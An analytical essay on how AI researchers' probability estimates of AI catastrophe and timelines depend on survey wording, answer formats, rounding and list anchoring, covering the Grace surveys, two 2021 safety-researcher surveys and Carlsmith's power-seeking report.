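Two researchers who both believe the risk is 6 percent may answer 5 and 10 because one rounds to the nearest 5 and the other to the nearest 10. In a group whose typical belief is around 6 or 7 percent, the median answer depends partly on how many people round to the nearest 10.

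AI researchers may round less than the public does. Giustinelli and colleagues found that people with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests gave finer answers. But the questions were about their own health and money, and someone who knows a lot about machine learning may still have only a rough idea of the chance of extinction. Grace's respondents also answered several other probability questions, so anyone with the public data could try to estimate their rounding habits in the same way.

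### Fifty percent as "I don't know"

Some round answers may not be probabilities at all. Several surveys in the 1990s asked people for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, and got suspiciously many answers of 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) ran two studies, reported in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, in which this "blip" appeared when people could write any number and vanished when they chose from a scale with the options printed on it. They concluded that the open format leads some people to write 50 as shorthand for "fifty-fifty", meaning that they have no idea.

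Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, tested this by asking 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then asking whether each answer was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. People who had answered 50 were more likely than others to say they did not know. When people said they did not know, their answers were also less closely related to their age, illnesses and visits to specialists, which suggests the answers contained less information about the actual risk. People with less education and weaker number skills answered 50 more often, and their greater tendency to say "don't know" accounted for this.

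The extinction questions used an open answer box, the format that produces the blip at 50. Anyone who wrote 50 to mean "no idea" counts as giving 10 percent or more, and a few such people could decide the median. If about 14 of the 661 people in the loss-of-control group (slightly more than 2 percent) did so, excluding them would bring the share answering 10 or more below half and the median below 10. Excluding the same proportion of the any-cause group would not raise its median, so the headline doubling would disappear.

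These answers would also raise the mean, since each 1 percent of respondents who write 50 adds half a percentage point to it. They might explain part of the gap of more than seven points between the means for the extinction questions and for "extremely bad" on the general question. The general question asks respondents to divide 100 points among five outcomes, which makes 50 a less natural way to express ignorance. If 5 percent of respondents wrote 50 in the open box but gave 10 to "extremely bad", they would account for two points of the gap.

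Some people who answer 50 percent may only mean that they don't know, but AI researchers are highly educated, and some of them do think the chance is about even. Ignorance also doesn't easily explain why the share of respondents giving "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 50 percent or more tripled between 2016 and 2022, since people were presumably just as likely to say "fifty-fifty" in 2016.

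### Could 5 percent stand for one in a million?

AI Impacts replies to its critics that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million risk would write 0 or 1, and the research on rounding supports this. Under any of the rules in the table, a 5 stands for at least 2.5 percent. Respondents were also clearly willing to write 0, since a quarter of them did on the general question in 2022.

A few people rounding carelessly could not have raised the 2022 median from below 1 percent to the reported figure. For the true median to be below 1 percent, at least half of the respondents would have to believe the risk is below 1 percent. In the survey, 25 percent answered 0, so another 25 percent would have to come from those who gave higher answers. Only 27 percent answered above 0 and below 10, so nearly all of them would have to have meant less than 1 percent, unless some of those who answered 10 or more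 did too.

The critics have a stronger case about the bottom of the scale. If people think of a percentage as a whole number, their answers don't show differences below 1 percent. A 0 may come from someone who thinks extinction is impossible, someone who thinks it has a one in a million chance, or someone who would say 0.4 percent if pressed. AI Impacts accepts that tiny fractions might better represent many of the 0s and 1s, but correctly points out that this has no effect on the median and almost none on the mean. If everyone who gave 0 in 2022 really thought the risk was 0.4 percent, the mean would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. The lost detail matters to anyone who wants to know what the least worried quarter of the field thinks, because 0.4 percent is 4,000 times as large as one in a million.

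The box does not require whole numbers. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.38 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, so people who are used to small probabilities do write them down. Data cleaning can raise small answers slightly, however. Grace and colleagues changed answers such as "<20" to 20, so a researcher who typed "<5" would count as saying 5, though such answers were probably rare.

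Rounding therefore can't explain why the median is 5 percent rather than something tiny, or why college graduates gave a far lower figure in the "1 in X" format. But this approach assumes that each person has a definite belief to round. Giustinelli and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and say that patterns in the answers cannot show whether people round for simplicity or because they have only a partial idea of the probability. A researcher who thinks the risk is somewhere between one in ten thousand and one in five may write 5 percent because it seems a reasonable number within that range.

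Follow-up questions could separate these cases. Manski and Molinari recommend asking people how much they rounded and why, and Giustinelli and colleagues suggest letting respondents give a range if they prefer. If most of the researchers who write 5 percent chose a range of 4 to 6 percent, the median would reflect a fairly definite opinion, but if they chose 0.01 to 20 percent, it would mostly reflect which number in that range they found easiest to write.

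## Timing questions in the same surveys: equivalent wordings, answers decades apart

Grace and colleagues also asked the researchers who answered the extinction questions, in the same survey, when machines would reach various abilities. These answers are a better test of whether people hold definite probabilities, because some of the timing questions are two ways of asking for exactly the same thing. The three extinction wordings describe different events, so a coherent person could answer them differently. Timing also matters for catastrophe estimates, since the chance of an AI disaster this century depends partly on how soon very capable AI arrives.

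### One curve, two ways of asking

Like the 2016 survey, the later ones asked for points on the same curve of probability over time in two ways. In the fixed-year format, respondents gave the probability that an event would happen within set periods, such as 10, 20 or 40 years. In the fixed-probability format, they gave the number of years until that probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent.

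Suppose a researcher thinks an event has a 30 percent chance of happening within 20 years. She should answer "30 percent" if a survey asks how likely the event is within 20 years, and "20 years" if it asks how long until the chance reaches 30 percent, since both answers describe the same point on her probability curve.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one format for the whole survey. The main timing question was about "high-level machine intelligence", their name for machines that outperform humans at every task. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50 percent after 17 years, in 2040, for the fixed-probability group and after 34 years, in 2057, for the fixed-year group. The published forecast of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups.

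This gap appears in the raw answers, so curve-fitting did not create it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the median person in the fixed-probability group expected a 50 percent chance in 20 years, while the median person in the fixed-year group gave 30 percent for 20 years and reached 50 percent only at 40. The original curves often missed one of a respondent's three points, but replacing them with curves that pass through all three barely changed the averages.

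The gap is also stable. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, reported that in 2016 the median fixed-probability answer was a 50 percent chance within 40 years, while the fixed-year group gave a 30 percent chance within 40 years. By 2023, the median fixed-probability answer was a 50 percent chance within 20 years, and the fixed-year group gave 30 percent for the same period. Either format seems able to detect a change in opinion, though the two give different estimates of when the machines will arrive.

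One possible cause is that the fixed-probability format suits only people who think the event will almost certainly happen. Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it never will cannot name a year by which the probability reaches 90 percent. Respondents to Grace's survey could type "never", which the researchers converted to 100 million years, but the survey didn't prompt them to do so. Another possibility is that people without a definite view give a plausible series of round numbers on whichever scale they get. The median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years in the fixed-probability format and 10, 30 and 50 percent in the other.

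*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* notes that forecasting researchers had already found differences between the two formats but had not established which is more accurate. The paper averages them, which is reasonable if the correct answer is between the two, but nobody has shown that it is.

### The same two formats in other studies

Analysis does not always confirm the gap between the two formats. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI systems would be able to feel and perceive from a point of view of their own. Each person gave either dates for set probabilities or probabilities for set dates. The median dates from researchers in the first group were 2030 for a 10 percent probability, 2050 for 50 percent and 2100 for 90 percent. Researchers in the second group gave a probability of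 25 percent by 2034 and 70 percent by 2100.

The formats disagree in the usual direction at 2100, with 90 percent in one and 70 in the other, but not in the near term. Linear interpolation between one group's 2030 and 2050 answers gives about 18 percent for 2034, less than the other group's 25 percent. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the formats in the date at which people reached 50 percent (p = 0.88). With about 1,400 respondents, they would probably have detected a twofold gap like the one in Grace's survey.

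Respondents to the fixed-probability format could not answer "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the resulting forecasts too early. The disagreement about 2100 fits that explanation. In a separate question, the researchers' average probability that AI will never have subjective experience was 29 percent.

In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues compared similar formats on questions that soon had answers, such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate at the end of May 2024. The 1,147 participants used both formats over five surveys. In the probability format, they divided 100 percent among ranges of values. In the quantile format, which resembles the fixed-probability one, they gave the values they thought the outcome had a 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 percent chance of falling at or below.

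People's accuracy was much more consistent in the quantile format, with a correlation of 0.58 between the first and last surveys, compared with 0.26 for probabilities. The quantile format is therefore better at identifying good forecasters, but this doesn't show that its answers are closer to the truth on average, and the questions concerned the near future. The quantile format also confused some participants, who gave values that were out of order, such as a higher value for 25 percent than for 50. At most, the study slightly supports the 17-year figure.

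### All tasks and all occupations

The gap is much larger between answers to two questions about what machines can do. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines would be able to do this for every occupation, which they called "full automation of labor". Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

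An occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. The gap was 69 years, compared with 77 in 2016 and 104 in 2022. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two questions, so the groups probably did not hold different views to begin with, and a gap in three surveys in a row is unlikely to be due to chance.

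The table shows the median answers before any curve-fitting, from Grace for 2016 and Adamczewski for 2023.

| What respondents had to estimate | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of all tasks | 40 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance of all occupations | 90 | 70 |
| Chance of all tasks within 20 years | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of all occupations within 20 years | 0.01% | 2% |

In 2016 the 20-year probabilities differed by a factor of a thousand. The effects of asking for years instead of probabilities, and about tasks instead of occupations, also add up. In 2023 researchers asked to give years for all tasks typically gave a 50 percent chance within 20 years, while those asked to give probabilities for all occupations typically gave 10 percent within 50 years.

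### Why might occupations come so much later?

Question order is one possible explanation for the gap. Before forecasting when all occupations would be automated, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and forecast a date for it. In 2023 they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics. Someone who has just given a distant date for that occupation cannot coherently give an earlier date for all occupations. Respondents asked about all tasks were not prompted to think of the hardest case.

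If this explains the gap, the occupation answers may be the better considered ones, since machines can do every task only once they can do the hardest one. But the earlier answers could also act as an anchor, pulling the final answer towards a distant date regardless of what the person would have thought on reflection. In 2017 Grace attributed the difference to asking about specific jobs. By 2025 she and her colleagues wrote that they did not know the cause.

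The questions also differ in that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". A respondent who expects a world war or an economic collapse could coherently give a later date for occupations. As a rough check, the raw mean probability within 20 years was 35 percent for all tasks, assuming no disruption, and 12 percent for all occupations, without that assumption. If the two events are the same, the 12 percent must be at least 35 percent multiplied by the chance of no disruption, so that chance is at most about a third. Researchers would then have to think a major disruption to science within 20 years is at least about two-thirds likely. Some may, but it is hard to believe that this is the average view.

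Respondents may also have understood the questions differently. "Full automation of labor" sounds economic, so some people may have thought about when companies would actually replace their workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasts, describes the estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, a reading the question told people to avoid. Researchers who typically spent about 16 minutes on the whole survey could have read it the same way. Others may have pictured a "task" as something short and well specified, and an occupation as including responsibilities that nobody can write down in advance.

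The survey can't separate the effect of question order from these misreadings, because everyone who saw the word "occupation" had also answered the preceding questions. Asking a random half of that group about all occupations first would test the effect of order. Asking everyone to assume that science continues would remove the other known difference.

As a third line of evidence, Grace and colleagues asked people how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and extended that rate into the future. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24-year forecast for all tasks than to the 93-year forecast for all occupations. This is weak support for the earlier date, because progress in areas people work on may be a poor guide to progress on tasks nobody has worked on yet.

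### How much of 2116 is extrapolation

The occupation date depends on curve-fitting far more than the task date does. The fixed-year questions stopped at 50 years, where the median answer was 10 percent, so most of those respondents never said when the chance would reach 50 percent, and their dates came from the fitted curve. Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method puts the 80 percent point for all occupations in 2843, a date that presumably no respondent had in mind.

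He also found that the average for 2080 and 2100 combines two large clusters of people, one with probabilities near zero and the other near one, so a forecast of about 50 percent around that time describes few of them.

Adamczewski recommends combining the two questions with equal weight, which gives a 50 percent chance by 2073, because he worries that readers will choose whichever of two headline results they prefer. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for all tasks or all occupations. Six of these gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. A combined figure would prevent this, but it hides the most informative fact about the answers, which is that two descriptions of nearly the same event produced dates 69 years apart.

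Which date we use affects how we should interpret the extinction answers. If researchers expect machines to outperform people at everything by about 2047, it is reasonable that the 100-year limit had little effect. If they expect it by about 2116, almost half the probability of reaching that point lies beyond the limit, so the limit should have had a larger effect, unless the danger comes mainly from less capable machines.

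### Answers that contradict themselves

Some individual respondents also broke the nesting rule. In 2023, 206 people, or 7.5 percent of those who answered the timing questions, gave at least one set of answers in which the probability fell as the date moved later. Grace and colleagues removed these 555 sets, which were 3.1 percent of the 17,793 they collected. In 2022, 5.3 percent of respondents gave such answers, which made up 1.8 percent of all sets.

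Many of these respondents probably misread the question. Someone who writes 50, 30 and 20 percent for the next 10, 20 and 50 years may be dividing 100 points among three periods of time. Grace and colleagues suspected this, so if a person had given falling probabilities anywhere, they also removed any of her other answers that added up to 100. This removed another 117 sets of answers from 67 people. (An appendix to the same paper gives the numbers of people as 196 and 7.)

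But the same misreading can produce answers that look normal. Suppose a researcher is sure that machines will be able to do every task within 40 years, and gives a 20 percent chance to the first ten years, 30 percent to the next ten and 50 percent to the last twenty. If she writes 20, 30 and 50, her numbers rise, and the analysis treats them as cumulative, which moves her 50 percent date from year 20 to year 40. Her answers stay in the data unless she also gave falling probabilities to another question.

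This misreading pushes fixed-year forecasts later, which matches the direction of the gap between the formats. Grace and colleagues removed too few answers to suggest that the misreading explains a doubling, but they caught only respondents who had made a visible mistake. Counting the remaining answers that add up to exactly 100 would give a better idea of how common the misreading is.

Removing incoherent answers is reasonable when the aim is to estimate a date, because a rising curve cannot fit falling probabilities. But it also makes the respondents look more consistent than they were. Grace and colleagues did not apply this filter to the extinction questions, where a single percentage cannot contradict itself. They removed only two answers there, both outside the range from 0 to 100. People who gave falling probabilities for the timing of AI therefore still count towards the 5 percent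 median for extinction, unless they skipped that question, and their answers to it may be no more carefully considered.

### One person's two answers about extinction

Researchers could compare each respondent's answer about extinction with the same person's answer to the general question about long-run effects. But Grace and colleagues compare the two only as group results, and Adamczewski's reanalysis covers only timing.

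The published totals still show that some people gave the narrower outcome the higher number. Across the three wordings, about 1,230 people gave 10 percent or more to extinction or disempowerment, but only about 1,030 gave 10 percent or more to "extremely bad" outcomes. Even if all 1,030 were among the 1,230, at least 200 people, about one in 13 of those who answered the extinction question, put extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or higher and "extremely bad" outcomes below 10 percent.

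Some of them may have had consistent reasons for this, but 200 is the minimum possible given the totals. That count leaves out anyone who gave, say, 10 percent to "extremely bad" outcomes and 30 percent to extinction, so the full count in the public data is probably higher.

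## Two 2021 surveys of AI safety researchers

A narrower question also drew the higher answers in two surveys of AI safety researchers published in 2021. Rob Bensinger ran his survey in May 2021 while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers are among the most pessimistic in the field. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reported answers collected in August 2020. The median answers to Bensinger's questions were two and three times as high as those in the other survey, although both surveys went to the same small community.

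### The two questionnaires

Bensinger asked two questions about how likely it was that the future as a whole would turn out "drastically less" valuable than it might have been, and let people write any number. In the research question, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". In the misalignment question, it was AI systems not doing "what the people deploying them wanted/intended". He asked both in case the answers differed, since someone who expects AI to go wrong even after an enormous research effort should give a lower answer to the research question.

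Clarke and colleagues asked respondents which of 33 percentages was "closest to your estimate of the probability" of an existential catastrophe due to AI "at any point in time". They used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which covers the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential. A catastrophe counted as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently.

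| | Bensinger's survey | The 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | About 117 | 135 |
| People who replied | 44 (38%) | 75 (56%) |
| Form of the answer | Any number | One of 33 options, from 0.0001% to 100% |
| Mean | About 30% (research), 40% (misalignment) | 23% |
| Median | 20% (research), 30% (misalignment) | 10% |

The 2020 respondents also estimated the risk within the next 50 years, giving a mean of 12 percent and a median of 5 percent. When they imagined that their own intellectual community did no further work on AI safety and governance, their estimates had a mean of 32 percent and a median of 25 percent. These answers are in a sensible order, so respondents were at least distinguishing between the questions.

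### The cause named in the question

The misalignment question is about AI systems that fail to do what their users intend. The 2020 question also covers people who use obedient AI to do terrible things, and wars that AI makes worse. Because it covers more scenarios, its answers should be at least as high, but its mean was 17 points lower.

The rest of the 2020 survey can be used to estimate how much lower the answers to the misalignment question should have been. Clarke and colleagues asked people to suppose that an AI catastrophe had happened and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. In three scenarios, AI systems pursue the wrong goals: a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world; many systems that training accidentally made influence-seeking later fail catastrophically; or systems pursue easily measured targets instead of what people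 care about. The other two were war and deliberate misuse.

The median share was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five scenarios and 20 percent for "other". The means were 15 to 18 percent for each of the five and 25 percent for "other". The median respondent gave the three wrong-goal scenarios 50 percent in total. Half of the 2020 survey's 23 percent gives a rough figure of 12 percent for something like misalignment, compared with 40 percent in Bensinger's survey. Counting all of "other" as misalignment too would raise the 2020 figure only to about 17 percent.

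Respondents disagreed a great deal, which these averages don't show. Nearly all (96 percent) gave 10 percent or less to at least one scenario, and every scenario got 70 percent or more from at least one person. A summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, cited this as another reason not to take Bensinger's results too seriously.

Part of the gap could come from respondents who drew the boundaries of the cause differently from the people asking. Three of Bensinger's respondents wrote down what they would have answered on another reading of the misalignment question:

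- One gave 50 percent, which included futures where advanced AI never arrives and humanity misses out on what it could have provided. On a narrower reading the answer was about 15.
- One gave 56 percent but would have said 38 if taking the words literally, because AI that disobeys a badly motivated user might do good.
- One gave 96 percent and would have said 85 if a developer who simply didn't care about the outcome could not count as having intended anything else.

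These three people's answers changed by 11 to 35 points depending on how they read the question, though their beliefs about AI stayed the same. If all three had given their lower number, the group's mean would have fallen by only about 1.5 points. Other respondents may have read the question just as broadly without leaving a comment.

The 2020 question was also ambiguous. Its definition technically covered a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved advanced AI would have prevented if anyone had built one. Clarke and colleagues had meant to include such cases and conceded that their instructions should have made this clear. A respondent who noticed would have given a higher answer, so this ambiguity doesn't help explain why the 2020 answers were lower.

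### How much value has to be lost

Both surveys define the outcome by lost value rather than deaths. Billions of people could live comfortably for a million years in a future that was still drastically worse than it could have been. The surveys' probability estimates are therefore not comparable with estimates of human extinction, and we should expect them to be higher.

The two definitions were meant to be nearly the same, since the 2020 survey also counted cases in which humanity survives but falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. But one of the people who ran that survey thought Bensinger's phrase sounds more likely than "existential catastrophe". He also suspected that some of his respondents had taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, despite the instructions.

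Neither questionnaire gave a threshold for "drastic". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* raises the question of how much of humanity's potential must be destroyed for an event to count as an existential catastrophe. Bensinger said afterwards that he would count the loss of a tenth of the galaxies humanity could reach. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) popularised the idea of existential risk, requires the loss of most of the potential. A future worth 60 percent of the best possible one is therefore a catastrophe by Bensinger's standard but not by Ord's. Bensinger had left the term vague because the threshold hardly matters to someone who thinks an AI disaster would destroy 98 percent or more of the future's value. It matters a lot to someone who expects moderate losses. One respondent, who gave 20 percent to both questions, reported that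 the answer was a compromise between a future that is merely less than ideal and one in which the world is destroyed.

Philosophers have not settled the definition either. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) writes that it is not completely clear what the term means, and considers whether to define it by the loss of expected value or the loss of potential. If a dictatorship takes over the whole world and has a 50 percent chance of eventually collapsing, the takeover immediately destroys a large share of the future's expected value. But if it collapses and humanity recovers, the loss of potential was never permanent. Two researchers with identical forecasts could disagree about whether to count the takeover as an existential catastrophe.

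These differences probably pushed Bensinger's numbers up relative to the others. Nobody has measured by how much.

### What a list of options tells people

Bensinger pointed to the list of answers as an important difference. Of the 33 options, which started at 0.0001 percent, 14 were below 10 percent and only two, 95 and 100, were above 90. In his view, offering so many low options made low answers seem normal to respondents.

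Decades of survey research support the idea that people read lists in this way. Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response alternatives*, compare a survey to a conversation, in which each side assumes that what the other contributes is relevant. Respondents therefore assume the researcher chose the options knowing how people usually answer. They take the middle of the list as typical and the ends as extreme, and place themselves relative to it.

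In the best-known experiment, 132 adults reported how much television they watched each day. Some chose from a list that ran from half an hour or less to over two and a half hours. The others chose from a list that ran from two and a half hours or less to over four and a half. Everyone could answer truthfully on either list, and both lists showed whether a person watched more than two and a half hours. On the low list 16.2 percent said they did, compared with 37.5 percent on the high list. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,899 people in 36 samples from several countries and found an effect of about half a standard deviation, the same as in the original.

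The middle option on the 2020 list, the 17th, was 20 percent. A respondent who took that to be the typical view and felt a little less worried than most would have chosen something like 10 or 15 percent.

A closer parallel comes from *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, in which Slovic and Monahan gave 191 people, mostly students, descriptions of 32 invented psychiatric patients and asked for the probability that each would harm someone in the next three years. About half chose from 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent. The rest chose from a list with five options below 10 percent, further options in steps of five, and "greater than 40%" at the top. The mean probability was 44 percent with the first list and 12 percent with the second. Yet the two groups ranked the patients in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.95. When 137 forensic clinicians, with an average of 12 years in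 practice, did the same task with eight of the patients, the means were 41 and 19 percent.

Slovic and Monahan concluded that people had chosen options by their position on the scale and paid little attention to the numbers. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, found the same effect when 409 psychiatrists and psychologists judged summaries of real cases. Teaching them how to make such judgements did not remove it.

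If AI safety researchers behaved like the clinicians, the list could account for the whole gap between the medians. The median answer to the misalignment question in Bensinger's survey was 30 percent. If that meant only "three-tenths of the way up", it would correspond to the tenth option on the 2020 list, which is 5 percent. The actual 2020 median was 10 percent, so even a weaker effect would be enough.

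Any such effect may have been weaker in the 2020 survey. Its list continued in steps of five up to 100, whereas the psychiatric list put everything above 40 into one option. The television effect also disappeared when people could refresh their memory with a programme guide, which suggests that lists most influence people who have little other information. Clarke and colleagues had tried to invite only people who had formed their own views about AI risk. But when their respondents rated their confidence in their estimates of the scenarios from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6, the median was 2. Many of Bensinger's respondents also commented that their numbers were unstable or would change if they thought for longer.

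The order of the options is probably less important than their spacing. Bensinger had to scroll down three pages to see numbers as high as 65 percent, but he leaned towards thinking that listing the low ones first had little effect. Schwarz and Hippler report that order effects are rare when the options form a natural scale, such as excellent to poor. This supports Bensinger's view, although five words on one page are much easier to take in than 33 numbers.

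### Why the comparison cannot settle it

Bensinger and a member of Clarke's team discussed the gap in the comments under Bensinger's results, shortly before Clarke and colleagues published theirs. The team member attributed it to a combination of the outcome definition, random noise and the influence of Bensinger, whose employer and high estimates many respondents knew about. He also noted that at least 5 of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey. Bensinger accepted that the groups differed but was surprised that the answers from outside MIRI were still so high, and he suggested the list of options as another explanation.

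Bensinger's figures allow a partial check of this. The five MIRI respondents had a mean of 80 percent on the misalignment question, and without them the overall mean falls from 40 to about 35 percent. Also excluding the people who named no employer, some of whom might have worked at MIRI, lowers it to 28 percent, five points above the 2020 mean. That leaves 22 people, and with opinions so widely spread, a five-point gap between means could easily be chance. But their median was still 26 percent, compared with 10 percent in the 2020 survey.

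Leaving out everyone who named no employer is a crude correction, because some of them may have been pessimists from elsewhere who preferred not to be identified. The surveys also had only four organisations in common on their invitation lists, and Bensinger wrote to OpenAI and DeepMind as well. The OpenAI staff who replied gave a mean of about 21 percent on the misalignment question, which lowered his overall result.

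Public discussion may have affected Bensinger's survey but not the other, whose respondents answered in 2020, months before the discussion took place. Bensinger decided to run his survey after criticising, on a public forum, an analysis that gave low probabilities to some AI disasters. There he quoted his own prediction that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than 10 percent to something close to his research question. Respondents who read this saw a number before answering and knew what Bensinger believed. Of the 19 respondents who fitted his description, 11 (58 percent) gave more than 10 percent. This was a smaller share than he had predicted, so respondents did not simply conform to his prediction.

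Social pressure can also push estimates down. A respondent to the 2020 survey later recalled feeling odd about answering 65 percent where they expected respected colleagues to answer only 10 percent.

The two surveys differed in outcome definition, cause, answer format, respondents, date and researcher, and people were not randomly assigned to them. Some people probably answered both, and matching their answers would have removed the differences between groups, but Bensinger left the names out of the data he published. Even a randomized experiment would have limited power in a community this small. If all 119 people who replied to either survey were split at random between the two questionnaires, and their answers varied as much as those of Grace's respondents, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in means of about 13 points. It could therefore confirm a gap of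 17 points, but it would have too few people to show how much of the gap came from the list and how much from the wording.

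## Estimates built from steps and scenarios: the Carlsmith report

Bensinger's respondents gave one number for a whole chain of events, whereas Carlsmith (2021) estimated each step separately. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, named six things that would all have to happen, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about 5 percent for an existential catastrophe by 2070. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

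### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's disaster scenario is narrower than the ones in most of the surveys. In it, AI systems with faulty goals gain power nobody meant them to have, and humanity permanently loses control. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and understand how power over people would affect those plans.

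The probability of each premise is conditional on the earlier ones being true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that all the premises are true. The table compares Carlsmith's answers with the median answers of a group of superforecasters who later worked through the same six steps.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
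|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some of those in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
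| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that skip a step. For example, someone might accidentally release a dangerous system that did not look attractive to use.

All six of Carlsmith's probabilities are multiples of 5 percent. If each could be off by up to 2.5 points either way, their product could range from 3.9 to 6.6 percent. His own uncertainty was much wider. Using low and then high values for every step gave him results of about 1 and about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

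Carlsmith's May 2022 note raising the estimate gave only the new total. Modest changes to the steps would have been enough to produce it. If the first five premises went from 65, 80, 40, 65 and 40 percent to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent, and the remaining premise stayed the same, the product would double to 10.4 percent.

### The same steps in other hands

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft and give their own probabilities for the premises. Carlsmith collected the answers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Twelve reviewers' overall estimates are public, and they range from 0.00002 percent (1 in 5 million) to more than 77 percent. The median is just under 3 percent. Half of the twelve gave 2 percent or less, and four gave 12 percent or more.

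Breaking the estimate into steps shows where the reviewers disagreed. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest overall estimate, assigning 0.1 percent to the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems and 0.5 percent to the one about disempowerment. If he had given both premises 40 percent, as Carlsmith did, his total would have been 0.7 percent, so these two answers account for nearly all of the gap between his estimate and the others. The reviewers also disagreed about when advanced AI systems would arrive, giving the first premise probabilities from 10 to over 99 percent.

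Some of this disagreement may be about what the premises mean. Carlsmith warned that they were imprecise, and that two people who disagreed about one of them might be interpreting it differently. Several reviewers asked for a clearer explanation of "agentic planning" or "strategic awareness".

The superforecasters came from a panel run by the company Good Judgment. In September 2022, 21 of them answered individually, and their median overall estimate was 0.3 percent. They and some colleagues then discussed the questions on a shared platform, and the final median, in May 2023, was 1 percent. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42 percent, compared with 21 percent for Carlsmith's, but their probabilities for the last three multiply to only 0.5 percent, compared with 25 percent for his.

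Part of that difference concerns values. Forecasters who think a world run by AI systems might turn out well should give the sixth premise a low probability, however likely they think such a world is. If the superforecasters had agreed with Carlsmith's 95 percent for that premise, the product of their probabilities would have been 0.5 percent instead of 0.2 percent.

Their medians for the six steps multiply to 0.2 percent, a fifth of their median overall answer. This can happen even if everyone multiplies correctly, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the individual products. But some of them did not multiply, and cases where someone's overall answer differs from the product of their steps are useful evidence about whether breaking the question into steps distorts an estimate.

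### Why named parts get more than the whole

Psychologists have studied a simpler kind of splitting, in which an event is divided into alternatives and any one of them is enough for it to happen. Standard probability theory attaches probabilities to events, but Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach them to descriptions of events. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but the second brings more to mind, and people judge it more likely.

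In the theory, every description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person can see for it. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A. The other main assumption is that a description of a whole gets no more support than its parts get when someone names them, so that s(whole) ≤ s(part 1) + s(part 2). Naming a part can remind people of a possibility they had overlooked, or make one they already knew about more vivid.

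Suppose "an AI disaster" has a support of 1 in someone's mind and "no AI disaster" has a support of 9. Her judged probability of disaster is 1/10, or 10 percent. If a survey instead asks about "an AI accident, a war, a takeover or any other AI disaster", the support might rise to 2, and her answer to 2/11, or about 18 percent. A survey could also unpack only the other side, into regulators stepping in, engineers fixing the fault, the technology stalling, or anything else that prevents a disaster. If that doubled the support for "no AI disaster" to 18, her answer would fall to 1/19, or about 5 percent.

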